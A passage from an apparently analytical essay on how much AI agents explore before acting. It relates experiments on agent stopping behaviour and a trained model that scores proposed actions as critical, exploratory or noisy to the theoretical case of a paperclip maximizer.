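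We can learn only a limited amount from these experiments about an agent with one fixed goal, because the agents in them follow instructions and training shaped when they stop looking. The agent in the bedroom probably stopped after one look because it had no task and its training had never rewarded it for looking around without one, not because it had worked out that further knowledge would be useless. Rewarding coverage makes an agent more like the knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, which looks for information whether or not it is useful. Neither kind of training shows how much an agent would explore if it valued knowledge only as a means to its goal.

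The experiments on stopping are closer to the paperclip case, because an outside measure of success determines when the agent has enough information. However, that measure covers only one question, and nothing the agent learns counts towards the next. In Task2Quiz, an agent that never found out whether a box was locked may have done just as well on its tasks. To test an agent with a lasting goal, researchers would have to give it a long series of related jobs, deduct points for every call, and score only the final total.

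### Judging a search before making it

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can judge an agent's proposed action before the agent takes it, which is directly relevant to the exhaustive search argument. Their model labels each action as critical, exploratory or noisy. A critical action closes an important gap, an exploratory one reduces uncertainty or tests a plausible idea, and a noisy one is repetitive, irrelevant or otherwise unlikely to help.

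Another model produced the training labels by reading complete records of successful runs and judging each action with hindsight. It labelled 60 per cent of the actions in web research as noisy, compared with 25 per cent in command-line work and 28 per cent in software engineering. So even agents that found the right answer on the web made many searches that contributed little. The new model had to predict these labels from what the agent could see before each action.

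On 3,000 new decisions, the trained model scored 70.5 per cent on a measure that gives the three labels equal weight and penalises both missed and mistaken ones. Random guessing would score about a third at best. The best general-purpose model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 59.9 per cent without special training. Actions in web research were the hardest to judge, and the trained model scored 60.9 per cent on them. An agent that relied on these judgements would still skip some useful searches and make some useless ones.

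Sun and colleagues also used the model to replace noisy actions with better ones before the agent carried them out. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this raised the average score on six benchmarks from 42.2 to 48.8. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the agent scored 40.9 without help, 44.1 when the actions to replace were chosen at random, and 48.1 when the trained model chose them. The better replacements therefore explain part of the gain, and the model's choice of which actions to replace explains the rest.

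When the agent judged and revised its own actions, its score fell to 39.3 on BrowseComp and from 37.1 to 30.7 on the command-line test. This suggests that an agent can't always tell which actions are worth taking, although poor replacement actions may also have lowered the scores.

With the trained model's help, the agent searched less and read more. On web questions, its longest unbroken series of searches fell from an average of 16.9 to 13.2, while the number of different pages it opened rose from 7.7 to 10.1. It had apparently been searching too much and reading too little. The researchers then fine-tuned the agent on successful runs that the model had guided. Without the model's help, the fine-tuned agent took 39 turns on BrowseComp instead of 56, but 90 instead of 78 on Doc2Repo, a test in which agents build software from scratch. Its scores improved on both.

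A paperclip maximizer would need more than these labels, because two searches can both count as exploratory even if one is likely to save ten clips and the other 10,000.
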